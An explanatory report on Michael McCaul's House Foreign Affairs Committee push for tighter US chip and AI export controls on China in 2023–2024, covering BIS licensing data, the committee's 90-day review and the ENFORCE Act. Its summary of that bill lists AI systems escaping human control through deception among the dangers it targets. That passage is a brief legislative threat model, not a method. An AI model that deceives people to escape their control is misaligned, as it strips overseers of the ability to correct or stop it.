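# Michael McCaul's House Foreign Affairs Committee and technology exports to China, 2023–2024

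## What the committee controls, and McCaul's case for treating chips and AI as security matters

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of the US House of Representatives from January 2023 to January 2025. The committee handles legislation on the export of "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses, and it oversees the Commerce Department office that licenses them. As chairman, McCaul pressed for tighter limits on the American chips, artificial intelligence (AI) systems and investment that reach China. He argued that the government should treat these exports as security matters even where that cost American companies sales. The chip industry replied that lost sales would weaken the companies that America's lead depended on.

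McCaul, a former federal prosecutor, had worked on the subject since at least 2020, when he led the China Task Force, a group of 15 House Republicans. The Hill reported that Democrats were supposed to join but opted out before its launch. McCaul told the paper that two-thirds of the group's legislative proposals were still bipartisan. That June, he and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, introduced the CHIPS for America Act to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. The bill offered a 40 percent tax credit for plants and equipment and $10 billion to match state and local incentives, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill Will Help Bring Production of Semiconductors*. Congress included its provisions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 but had not yet funded them, according to *McCaul and Matsui lead effort to urge Biden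 Administration to strengthen funding* (2021), from McCaul's office. McCaul pursued the bill because so much advanced chipmaking took place in Taiwan. In the committee's *McCaul Discusses Great Power Competition, Competing with China During Milken Institute Panel* (2023), he put the island's share at 90 percent and said he had wanted to move as much of it as possible to America or allied countries.

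### The chair's powers and their limits

A House chair sets the committee's agenda, calls its hearings, picks the witnesses and presides, according to *House Committee Chairs*, by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The chair also decides which bills get a markup, the meeting at which members debate, amend and vote on a bill before it goes to the full House. The choice of starting text matters because every provision in it survives unless a member persuades a majority to change it, according to the service's *The Committee Markup Process in the House of Representatives* (2025). Members who dislike the chair's choices can force a vote on whether to take up a bill, and a majority can compel a meeting on a bill the chair has ignored. They very rarely do either, because the majority party protects its control of the agenda and backs its chair on procedural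 votes.

The committee's power to get records comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind most American controls on dual-use exports. Its *Enforcement* section requires the executive branch to make licence applications and other licensing information available to a committee of jurisdiction when its chair or its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, asks. No committee vote is necessary, and Gregory Meeks of New York, the ranking Democrat, had the same right as McCaul. The committee may not publish what companies submitted in confidence unless the full committee finds that secrecy would harm the national interest. If the executive branch refuses a request, the chair may be able to issue a subpoena. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* shows that most House committees let the chair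 do so, many of them on condition that the chair consults or notifies the ranking member. The President must also notify the committee before amending the export regulations and explain the reasons, but the statute requires only notice, so the committee cannot block a change by objecting to it.

None of this allows a chair to refuse a licence or blacklist a Chinese company. Those decisions belong to the executive branch, and Congress can override it only by passing a law. McCaul had less control over legislation because his committee shared jurisdiction with others. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Rules of The House of Representatives of The United States*, in an edition from the late 2000s, put export controls under Foreign Affairs but international finance and securities under Financial Services, which gives that committee a claim on bills about American investment in China. Energy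 and Commerce handles foreign communications, which gives it a claim on bills about apps such as TikTok. The record for the U.S. House of Representatives' *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America Act* (2020) shows that the chips bill went to six House committees.

Once a committee has approved a bill, its chair has to consult the party leadership about time on the House floor. In the Senate, the Banking Committee handles export controls, according to its *Subcommittee Jurisdiction*. A bill that McCaul's committee approved by a wide margin could therefore still stall in the Banking Committee, whose main work is not foreign affairs.

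### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues export licences. According to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), the Reagan administration separated this work from the department's export promotion arm in 1985 but left both under the same secretary. McCaul would later emphasise this shared oversight.

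An exporter first has to classify the item. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a number, a description and a reason for control, such as national security. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will use it and for what. Anything under BIS jurisdiction that is not on the list is labelled EAR99 and usually needs no licence. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration describes EAR99 items in its *China Country Commercial Guide* as generally "low-technology consumer goods", a description McCaul rejected.

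Whether an exporter needs a licence can also depend on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and bodies that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy, and an exporter typically needs a licence to send them even an EAR99 item. Many listings carry a "presumption of denial", meaning that the applicant should expect a refusal. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022) pointed to gaps left by partial listings of corporate groups and by narrow technical thresholds. The restrictions on SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, applied only to technology for making chips below 10 nanometres (smaller is more advanced).

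An application can pass through as many as five stages. Fergusson and colleagues give the time limits, though requests for further information can pause them.

| Stage | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| First review | BIS, after State, Defense and Energy have had the chance to recommend approval or denial | BIS acts or refers the case within 9 days; the other agencies have 30 days, and silence counts as no objection |
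| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary selects | 14 days after the agencies' deadline |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to vote |
| Export Administration Review Board | The secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to vote |
| President | The President | 5 days to appeal, no limit on the decision |

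Most American exports to China did not need a licence. The Congressional Research Service estimated that $22.6 billion of the $124.6 billion exported in 2020 involved technology on the Commerce Control List. Only $478 million of that needed a licence.

### The case for refusing by default

McCaul set out his reasoning in a December 2023 report on BIS by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republicans. Most of the report deals with the bureau's handling of licences, but the opening chapters make a general argument that begins with military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of making civilian technology available to the armed forces. McCaul quoted Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, who thought that any technology Chinese officials found useful for military or security purposes would reach users in those fields "pretty much no matter what". Chinese law might even require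 a buyer to hand over an item that American law forbade it to pass on. McCaul concluded that licensing officials should presume that every Chinese entity will divert technology to military or surveillance uses.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence for it. A state's ability to call on any company's technology does not show that it does so in most sales. McCaul had cases, including Intel and Nvidia chips that a state institute had imported for China's top nuclear-weapons laboratory, but these show only that diversion happened, not how often. The Congressional Research Service had been more careful in 2022, reporting that some experts thought the policy "may challenge" American officials' ability to tell military users from civilian ones. McCaul's presumption makes most sense as a rule for officials who cannot tell the two apart.

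He argued that they cannot, because Chinese assurances are unreliable and inspectors have no way to test them. He listed promises that Beijing had broken, including those over the South China Sea and Hong Kong. Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department official, asked in the report why leaders with that record would honour conditions on the use of American technology. Broken promises by the government are at best indirect evidence of what a particular company will do with a particular machine. The point about inspection is stronger, because American officials need Beijing's consent for each visit to a buyer and make few visits.

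McCaul also argued that the United States and its allies had leverage, because China could not produce advanced chips on its own. It relied on a small group of democratic countries for chip architecture, design software, machine tools and fabrication plants. If the United States and a handful of allies cut off all of these, he argued, China's plans "may become prohibitively costly and time-intensive". This was a modest claim. He predicted delay and expense, and only if the allies joined in. He added that the window for such action was narrowing.

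The alternative was to innovate faster and stay a generation or two ahead. McCaul supported this and had written a bill to pay for it, but he thought innovation alone would fail, given the size of China's subsidies and its success in stealing technology or inducing companies to transfer it. In a September 2023 interview that the committee posted as *ICYMI* (2023), he acknowledged that China was very good at stealing American technology, "but for God's sake, we don't have to sell it to them". A report from the Asia Society and the Hoover Institution, which the trade newsletter WTTL covered that July, said that constraining China was not enough and that America had to run faster and harder. That position is compatible with McCaul's but puts more emphasis on innovation.

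McCaul therefore argued that BIS should apply a "policy of denial" to all exports to China of items it controls for national security reasons. The regulations already presumed denial where an item would contribute directly and significantly to China's military, but they set a general policy of approval for buyers who claimed civilian status. Under McCaul's policy, claiming civilian status would no longer help a buyer get approval.

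### The industry's objection, and McCaul's replies

Chipmakers had made the opposing case to the Biden administration five months before the report came out. In October 2022 the Commerce Department had restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Fortune's *Semiconductor CEOs head to Washington to fight China chip sales restrictions* (2023) reported that by July 2023 equipment makers such as Applied Materials had cut billions of dollars from their revenue projections, and that Nvidia was losing sales of its AI chips. On 17 July the heads of Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm met administration officials. They warned that the controls could harm American leadership of the industry and asked for a pause before any new ones, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported.

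The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents 99 percent of the American industry by revenue, made the argument publicly the same day. In the *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023), it called China the largest commercial market for commodity semiconductors and said that access to that market protected the benefits of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act. It warned that "overly broad, ambiguous, and at times unilateral restrictions" would make American companies less competitive, disrupt supply chains and bring more Chinese retaliation. It asked the administration to hold off on further restrictions until officials had assessed the effects with industry and could keep controls narrow, clear and fully coordinated with allies.

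Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, reportedly told officials that without Chinese orders there would be much less need for projects like the company's planned factory complex in Ohio, according to Tech Wire Asia's *China chip curbs should be relooked into*. The objection was awkward for McCaul in particular because it set his export policy against his manufacturing policy.

McCaul responded the next day with a brief statement, published by the committee as *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls* (2023). He backed the October 2022 rules, called for an update to keep advanced AI technology from China's military, and said the White House "must put national security ahead of commercial interests". He did not answer the industry's argument that lost revenue would itself damage security by leaving less money for research and factories at home.

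In the December report, McCaul argued that refusing every licence to export controlled items to China would hardly affect the economy, because those exports were worth $1.5 billion in 2021, about 1 percent of all American exports to China. That figure understates the trade his policy would affect. It predates the October 2022 rules, which brought a new and valuable class of AI chips under control. It also excludes listed technology exported without a licence, worth $22.1 billion in 2020, some of which a policy of denial could also cover. And McCaul wanted BIS to presume denial for everything sold to companies on the Entity List, including EAR99 items. In 2020, BIS reviewed applications worth $112 billion for software and technology exports to China, a total that the Congressional Research Service thought might reflect such sales, although application values overstate actual shipments.

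McCaul and the association were closer on unilateral controls than their statements suggest. Fergusson and colleagues had warned in 2021 that a control can fail, and also hurt American firms, if buyers can get the same item elsewhere. McCaul accepted this. His report criticized the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-country body that coordinates dual-use controls, because one member can approve a sale that another has refused. It called for binding agreements among smaller groups of allies and cited the January 2023 deal in which the Netherlands and Japan agreed to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with Washington's. The two sides disagreed about what to do in the meantime. The association wanted coordination with allies before any restrictions, while McCaul wanted controls in place before a technology had proved dangerous. He also opposed easing controls to improve relations with China,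 saying in the September interview that "you don't stop your export controls" just to have talks.

A different objection arose that autumn, when SMIC turned out to be making 7-nanometre chips despite the controls. On 6 October, McCaul and Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House select committee on China, wrote to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. In the letter, which the committee published as *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce's Export Control Failures* (2023), they argued that the bureaucracy was failing export controls and that the controls themselves were "not failing national security". They blamed BIS for lifting controls on some chipmaking tools in 2015 and for leaving loopholes in SMIC's listing in 2020.

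This argument has some merit, given the 10-nanometre threshold. But it can fit almost any result, since Chinese success can be taken as proof of a leak and failure as proof that controls work. SMIC's progress is also a poor measure of how far the rules slowed Chinese AI, because developers had other ways to get computing power. McCaul's report noted that the AI companies iFlytek and SenseTime, both on the Entity List, were reportedly renting access to restricted chips through third parties.

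The Commerce Department tightened its rules on AI chips on 17 October 2023. McCaul welcomed the change, saying in the committee's *McCaul Statement on Commerce's Updated Rules on AI Chip Exports* (2023) that AI chips were "at the heart of U.S. national security" and could "supercharge weapons and state surveillance". He also asked for vigilance against workarounds. The industry association SEMI (2023) cited "the risks of unilateral and broad controls" in its response the same day.

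By the following spring he was applying the argument to AI systems themselves. On 22 May 2024, speaking for the ENFORCE Act, his bill to give BIS clear authority over AI exports, he compared AI's potential to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb: "this changed everything, and AI will have the same impact" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*, 2024). The comparison follows from what he had said about the military stakes of chips, but it is less apt as a guide to controlling AI. The Manhattan Project was a secret government programme, whereas private companies build AI and sell it around the world, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download. In the same speech McCaul assured his colleagues that the bill would not affect open-source models.

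## Getting the licensing records and reviewing the export bureau

McCaul's case depended on what BIS was approving, which he could learn only from the bureau's own records. He first asked for them on 9 November 2020, as the committee's senior Republican, in a letter to President Trump's commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross. He requested quarterly data on license applications under several sets of rules, including the Entity List. For each application, he asked for the exporter, buyer, item, estimated value, decision and the agencies BIS had consulted.

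BIS answered in May 2021, under a new administration, with data on only two companies, the chipmaker SMIC and the telecoms company Huawei. The committee published the totals that October. The Congressional Research Service (2022) reported that BIS had approved 113 licences worth $61.4 billion for Huawei between November 2020 and April 2021.

Becoming chairman allowed McCaul to press harder. On 13 January 2023, McCaul (2023) reissued six requests to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and gave her two weeks to comply. The letter warned that the committee would otherwise use its powers, including "compulsory process", which in practice means a subpoena. He attached a list of what he had requested and what he had received.

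| Request | What McCaul wanted | What he had received by January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Licensing data every three months | One set, on SMIC and Huawei only |
| March 2021 | All licence decisions on SMIC | Nothing |
| August 2021 | An Entity List designation for Honor, Huawei's former phone business, and a briefing | A letter of just over a page, and no briefing |
| March 2022 | Monthly licence decisions on SMIC, and news of talks with allies | A two-page letter without licensing data |
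| July 2022 | Written answers after a hearing with Alan Estevez, the head of BIS | Nothing |
| November 2022 | Documents on the October 2022 chip rules, chip licensing and end-use checks | A two-page letter, and 13 letters in which BIS had told exporters they needed licences |

ECRA supported only some of these requests, because it covers licensing information but does not require BIS to give briefings or blacklist a company. McCaul's strongest claim was to the licensing data, of which BIS had produced one incomplete set in more than two years.

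BIS sent a second set on 31 January, four days after the deadline. This one covered all the Chinese companies on the Entity List, but only for the first three months of 2022.

### What the $23 billion measured

McCaul raised the new totals with Estevez on 28 February, at the committee's first hearing of the new Congress. BIS had approved licences worth more than $23 billion in three months and denied 8 percent of applications. McCaul asked how those figures fitted with Estevez's assurance that BIS was doing everything in its power to keep sensitive technology from China's military.

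Estevez replied that the Entity List "is not a blanket embargo", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's transcript, *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression* (2023). Some listed companies had their own licensing rules. Huawei's rules, which the Trump administration had written, still allowed sales of technology below 5G. He added that these policies were under assessment.

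The committee agreed at the hearing to publish the totals without naming exporters or describing items. Meeks did not object, but he thought the figures could mislead and had asked BIS to write an accompanying explanation. McCaul released the full count that Friday. BIS had approved 192 applications, denied 19 and returned 31 without action, the South China Morning Post reported. The approval rate was 79 percent, and the licences averaged about $120 million each. A return is not always a refusal, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023) lists missing documents and a request from the applicant among the reasons.

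Some newspapers misreported the period covered by the $23 billion in licenses. The Washington Times (2023) gave it as six months, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023) gives it as 3 January to 31 March 2022. The six-month period applies to the earlier figures for Huawei and SMIC.

Reading the $23 billion as sales was a more serious mistake. A licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security generally lasts four years, and applicants give a good-faith estimate of how much they hope to ship in that time. Many exporters ship less, according to the bureau's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). A licence for $100 million might therefore lead to $25 million of exports a year, or to none. The listed company may also be an intermediary that never keeps the goods.

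McCaul's $1.5 billion figure for licensed exports to all of China in 2021 covers only goods on the Commerce Control List that were shipped that year. The $23 billion is the value of goods that suppliers were licensed to ship over several years. BIS said these were mainly EAR99 and other items that raised no significant security concern. The $23 billion could also include goods made outside the United States, which do not count as American exports. Since August 2020, suppliers had needed a licence to sell Huawei many foreign-made products if the manufacturer used certain American technology.

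In 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved $222 billion in licences involving listed Chinese companies, according to its *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024). All American exports to China that year came to roughly $150 billion, by McCaul's figures.

BIS also argued that the approval rate was a poor guide to how strict it was, because it publishes its policy for each listed company and exporters rarely apply for licences they expect it to refuse. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used McCaul's statement as an example of failing to give the full picture. These are good reasons not to infer from the 8 percent that officials were ignoring their own rules, but they do not address McCaul's other complaint, that the rules were too lax. If the published policy allows most sales to Huawei,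 exporters will apply for those sales and BIS will approve them.

In July 2024, more than three and a half years after McCaul's first letter, the committee got data covering a much longer period. At its request, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a summary of 3,934 applications involving listed Chinese companies from 2018 to 2023. BIS had approved 2,641 of them, worth about $335 billion, and had denied, revoked or returned 1,293, worth $545 billion. It thus approved two-thirds of the applications but only 38 percent of their value. BIS cited exercise equipment, office furniture and touchscreen sensors as examples of what it had approved for Huawei. It chose those examples itself and did not break down the $335 billion by type of item, so they do not show how much of the total was equally harmless. The committee's Republican staff received more data that week that BIS did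 not publish, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

### The 90-day review

McCaul had promised in October 2022 to carry out a 90-day review of BIS if he became chairman, according to Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*. He told the February hearing that he had launched it, and published it on 7 December 2023. In the January letter, he had written that one of its main aims was to decide whether the Commerce Department should keep running export controls. His staff blamed many of the bureau's failings on its place in a department that promotes exports, but they did not recommend moving it.

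The review reported that nearly 98 percent of the listed items that American companies exported to China in 2020 went without a licence, and that BIS approved nearly 90 percent of applications for listed items in 2021. Licensing officers never saw most of the unlicensed exports because the rules allowed them without a licence. The 98 percent figure therefore supports McCaul's argument for broader controls, but it is not evidence that officials approved applications without proper scrutiny.

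Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of licensing, gave a different account when she testified to the committee's oversight subcommittee on 12 December. Kendler (2023) said that in 2022 BIS and the other agencies had reviewed 5,064 applications for China and had denied or returned about 26 percent. Reviews took about 90 days on average, compared with 43 for other countries. Applications for China had fallen by 26.2 percent from the year before, which she offered as evidence that companies were holding back. Her figures are for a later year than the review's and cover a wider range of items, so they do not refute its findings.

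The review has weaknesses as evidence. The committee's majority staff wrote it and relied on unnamed current and former officials for some of the most damaging charges, including the claim that BIS routinely ignored other agencies' advice on how to classify technology. They also drew "extensively" on Stephen Coonen, the former Defense Department official, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*. The review's notes cite his paper for the 90 percent approval rate, the $1.5 billion figure and the number of inspections in China. China Tech Threat, a group that campaigns for stronger controls, published the paper that May, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Completely Failing to Stop Sensitive Tech Exports to China* (2023). Coonen's long experience of licensing made him a useful witness, but he was also an advocate, and the committee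 adopted several of his proposals.

One of the staff's anecdotes complicates their account of a commerce bureau overruling the security agencies. An exporter had applied to send controlled technology to a company that was on the Entity List for its role in Xinjiang. The State Department had concerns, but Defense agreed with Commerce that the export was unrelated to the reason for the listing. The exporter got its licence despite a presumption of denial.

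### How many licences a majority vote would have changed

The staff wanted the Operating Committee, which reviews disputed license applications, to decide by majority vote instead of leaving most decisions to its chair, a career BIS official. They thought Commerce might be abusing the chair's power and cited three fiscal years of BIS data as evidence.

| Fiscal year | Cases sent to the committee | Decisions without consensus | Decisions against the agency majority | Share of decisions without consensus |
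|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 336 | 112 | 18 | 16.1% |
| 2018 | 326 | 121 | 19 | 15.7% |
| 2019 | 380 | 179 | 23 | 12.8% |
| Total | 1,042 | 412 | 60 | 14.6% |

In 2019, the chair went against the majority in 23 of 179 decisions, or 12.8 percent. There were 60 percent more decisions without consensus than in 2017, but the share in which the chair overrode the majority was falling.

A majority rule would have affected at most 60 decisions in three years, or about 20 a year. BIS processed more than 41,000 applications in fiscal 2021, so at that volume the rule would affect roughly one application in 2,000. The true number may be lower, because some of the 60 may have been among the 61 cases that agencies appealed in those years to the next panel, which already votes by majority. The totals also don't show how many of the 60 were approvals that the other agencies opposed, or how many concerned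 China.

The staff's best answer was that officials disagreed more often than the formal disputes show. They thought five days was too little time to prepare an appeal in a complicated case, so officials may give up early. A majority rule might also change how the chair behaves before any vote. Coonen wanted to go further and treat a two-to-two tie as a denial, which could affect more cases, but the data do not record ties.

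### Inspections, money and the recommendations

BIS can check how a buyer uses an American product by visiting the site. Between 2016 and 2021 its officers made about 55 of these end-use checks a year in China, covering less than 1.5 percent of the roughly 4,000 active licences there. Under a 2004 agreement with Beijing, BIS has to request a check within 180 days of shipment. The staff found that more than 100 days could pass between a request and a visit, which gives the buyer time to move a machine.

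By the time the review came out, the number of checks had risen sharply. Matthew Axelrod, the assistant secretary for enforcement, told the 12 December hearing that China had blocked every check for more than two years until BIS changed its policy in October 2022. If a government now fails to arrange a check within 60 days, BIS may put the company on its Unverified List and, after another 60 days, on the Entity List. Axelrod (2023) reported that BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in fiscal 2023, a record. That would be only about 3 percent of 4,000 licences, but the increase suggests that the threat of a listing can win access without a new agreement.

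McCaul doubted that BIS was carrying out the threat. He and Gallagher complained in their October letter to the White House, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, that BIS had taken 27 companies off the Unverified List in August. The companies had been on it for an average of 728 days.

Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, thought the bureau's main problem was a lack of resources. He told the oversight subcommittee on 11 May 2023 that demands on the bureau had changed radically since his time there and that it needed "at least a doubling of their current budget", with the people and expertise to match. He suggested that Congress might even quadruple its resources, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023).

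The staff's findings gave Wolf some support. A former official told them that BIS had employed one person proficient in Mandarin, and they cited an outside study that found analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) called the bureau understaffed. Yet in the same week McCaul, Gallagher and Elise Stefanik, who chaired the House Republican Conference, said that its failings were "not a matter of money, but political will". According to AJOT's *Key Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs*, they said extra funds would depend on BIS becoming "a true national security agency". This gave Republicans some leverage over BIS, but it also postponed hiring the linguists and analysts that stricter controls would require. At the December hearing Andy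 Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about a Republican proposal to cut the Commerce Department's budget by 40 percent. BIS replied that it would lose a tenth of its enforcement agents even if its funding only returned to the 2022 level.

The review listed 15 problems and proposed remedies for each. Besides the policy of denial for controlled exports to China, the main proposals were these:

- BIS should define a presumption of denial as refusal in essentially every case, or Congress should do so by law.
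- BIS should review EAR99 technology and bring sensitive items under control.
- BIS should adopt a broader definition of a Chinese military company and extend Entity List limits to the subsidiaries of listed companies.
- The Commerce Department should renegotiate the inspection agreement with Beijing or restrict exports further.
- Congress should require regular reports on licences for listed companies, let BIS charge fees for some licences, and replace the "willfulness" standard that made criminal prosecutions difficult.

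Much of the list needed no legislation. BIS could have adopted the denial policies and the subsidiary rule by regulation.

### SMIC, Huawei and a Chinese police institute

The dispute over SMIC began with the wording of its Entity List entry, whose strictest limits covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at or below the 10-nanometre threshold. In March 2021 McCaul and Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator from Florida, asked Raimondo to raise the threshold to 16 nanometres and to cover anything "capable of producing" such chips. The wording mattered because a machine that makes advanced chips can often make older ones too, and so is not uniquely required for either. They repeated the request a year later, noting that BIS was denying less than 1 percent of applications to supply SMIC. The October 2022 rules gave McCaul much of what he had asked for through countrywide limits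 on logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres.

SMIC went on to make 7-nanometre chips. In October 2023 McCaul and Gallagher called for full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei, which would cut both off from American technology and the American financial system. Two months later Kendler still cited SMIC as evidence that the controls were working, because the company had removed 14-nanometre production from the services listed on its website. This was weak evidence, because SMIC was already making more advanced chips. Her better example was that China's only maker of lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, had made no major advance beyond 90 nanometres.

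McCaul's staff argued that SMIC had almost certainly used American technology to make the 7-nanometre chips and that this should count as a violation. When Estevez returned to the committee on 21 March 2024, he said that SMIC had potentially broken American law by making a chip for Huawei. This was closer to McCaul's view, but it was not a finding that SMIC had broken the law. By July, BIS had revoked eight Huawei licences that year, but it was still reviewing many Huawei and SMIC applications case by case.

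The two sides also disagreed about what counted as tough enforcement. In April 2023 BIS fined the American hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling to Huawei without licences. Axelrod called it the largest standalone administrative penalty in the bureau's history. McCaul's staff pointed out that the illegal sales had exceeded $1 billion and that Seagate could pay over five years. Some observers told the staff that a company might see such a fine as a risk worth taking.

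Subcommittee members spent much of the December 2023 hearing on BIS's recent decision to remove a forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security from the Entity List, where it had been since 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang. Kendler said the listing had hindered Chinese cooperation against fentanyl. Axelrod acknowledged that the decision had less to do with the institute than with other factors, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders*. The removal was a clear example of trading export controls for better relations, which McCaul opposed, although the administration could point to about 100,000 American deaths a year from fentanyl.

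### The rule on subsidiaries

The executive branch later acted on the recommendation about subsidiaries. BIS usually listed companies one at a time, so an exporter could often sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed parent. When BIS listed the server maker Inspur Group in 2023, some American suppliers reportedly planned to keep shipping to its subsidiaries. SenseTime, the surveillance company, told investors that its listing had not materially affected its business.

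McCaul's staff wanted each listing to cover the whole corporate group. They asked BIS, at a minimum, to adopt the Treasury Department's 50 percent rule, which extends sanctions to any company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by sanctioned parties. The Treasury adds the sanctioned parties' shares together, so the rule covers a business owned 30 percent by one sanctioned company and 25 percent by another.

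BIS issued a rule of this kind for the Entity List on 29 September 2025. The review may have helped make the case for it, but BIS acted almost two years after the review, under the second Trump administration, and the Treasury model was already familiar. Six weeks later, on 10 November, BIS suspended the rule after President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it. Exporters went back to checking whether the particular subsidiary was on the list.

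## Writing bills on AI models, remote access and licensing decisions

BIS could write the subsidiary rule itself because ECRA already allowed it. McCaul believed two other gaps required new legislation. BIS could keep an advanced chip out of China, but he doubted it had clear power to stop an American company from sending an AI model there, or a Chinese company from renting such a chip in another country. His committee approved a bill to address each gap, along with several that would change how officials make licensing decisions.

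### The ENFORCE Act

McCaul introduced the ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315) on 8 May 2024 with John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who by then chaired the select committee on China, and two Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois and Susan Wild of Pennsylvania. In a summary of the bill, the House Foreign Affairs Committee warned that a leading American company could sell its most powerful AI system to China without applying for a licence. The committee was also worried that American researchers could join Chinese laboratories and work on AI that might help to make bioweapons or hack American infrastructure, and that BIS would have no way to respond.

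As introduced, U.S. Congress' *ENFORCE Act* (2024) applied to "covered" AI systems, those that performed well at tasks that posed a serious risk to national security and foreign policy. Its three examples of such tasks were making it easier to build or use weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. The bill counted model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, as part of an AI system.

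The definition also covered models that did not yet do any of these things, if someone could foreseeably modify them to do so or if they resembled models in which such abilities had emerged unexpectedly. Safeguards added by the developer did not exempt a model. The Commerce Department was to replace this definition within a year, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments. The bill set no computing threshold or test, so BIS would have decided most of what the law meant.

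The President could require Americans anywhere in the world to get a Commerce Department licence before exporting a covered system or transferring it within a foreign country. The President could also require a licence for other activities that might support such a system's design, development or use. Under the second power, an engineer who took no files abroad might still need a licence to work for a Chinese laboratory. BIS had used a similar power in October 2022 to limit American help for advanced chip plants in China. The bill extended both powers to other emerging technologies that the government had identified as essential to national security, but it did not require BIS to use either.

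Supporters tended to describe the bill more narrowly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* presents it as only settling that BIS's authority extends to the weights of covered systems, which leaves out the power over Americans' work.

It also leaves out the bill's last section, which the committee described as an update to an obsolete reference. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, generally stops the President from blocking trade in information such as publications and films. An exception covers material controlled under an export statute that Congress has since repealed. The bill replaced the reference to that statute with one to ECRA, but it also removed words that had limited part of the exception to controls against weapons proliferation and terrorism. This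 might have let a president use sanctions powers against any information controlled under ECRA, including model weights.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which has nearly 400 members, asked the committee not to advance the bill. In its letter *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024), SIIA argued that licensing would delay American models and create an opening for foreign companies with weaker safety practices. It noted that a national commission on AI had recommended controls on chips and chipmaking equipment instead of models. It also argued that AI systems change constantly and that there was no agreed way to measure the risks the bill described.

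The point about constant change is overstated, because a model's weights stay the same until its developer trains it again. Each new version might still need a fresh decision from BIS, however. The point about measurement is stronger, because the definition depended on dangerous abilities but included no way to test for them. The association wanted Congress to wait for the reporting process set up under President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

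### The promise about open-source models

The bill as introduced did not exempt open-source models, although McCaul said at the 22 May markup that they would be unaffected. Its definition covered any software that posed the risks described, whether the developer kept the weights private or let anyone download them.

The day before, the American Civil Liberties Union and three other groups had warned the committee about this. The ACLU (2024) argued that publishing a model online would count as an export because it makes the model available abroad. BIS already exempted "published" software, but only if people could pass it on without restrictions. Many developers release models with conditions, such as a ban on harmful uses, so the exemption might not cover those models. The groups asked Congress to tell BIS, in the bill or in a committee report, to make the exemption fit open AI systems.

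The licensing power covered items "not subject to control under this subchapter". BIS does not normally control published software, so a president might have used this phrase to require licences even for models that qualified for the exemption.

McCaul's assurance is therefore better understood as a prediction of how BIS would use the power. The sponsors made another prediction when they announced the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control* states that the bill would give BIS no authority over existing systems, but the introduced text had no cut-off date. If BIS had kept to McCaul's promise, a Chinese company could still have downloaded any model whose developer chose to publish it, despite the controls.

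The ACLU also expected the bill to have trouble in court. A federal appeals court had held that source code is protected speech, and the bill covered the whole AI system, including any code. Judges might therefore ask for evidence that the danger was real and that the controls were no broader than necessary. The three harms listed in the bill were only examples, which made it harder to defend as narrow. The objection is weaker for model weights alone, because, as the ACLU acknowledged, lawyers disagreed about whether publishing them is speech.

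### Why the bill stalled, and whether BIS needed it

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 3. In a later summary of its China legislation, the committee described the bill as a control on exporting "military-grade" model weights to foreign adversaries. The introduced text did not limit controls to "military-grade" weights, a phrase it never used, and it let the President require licences for exports to any country.

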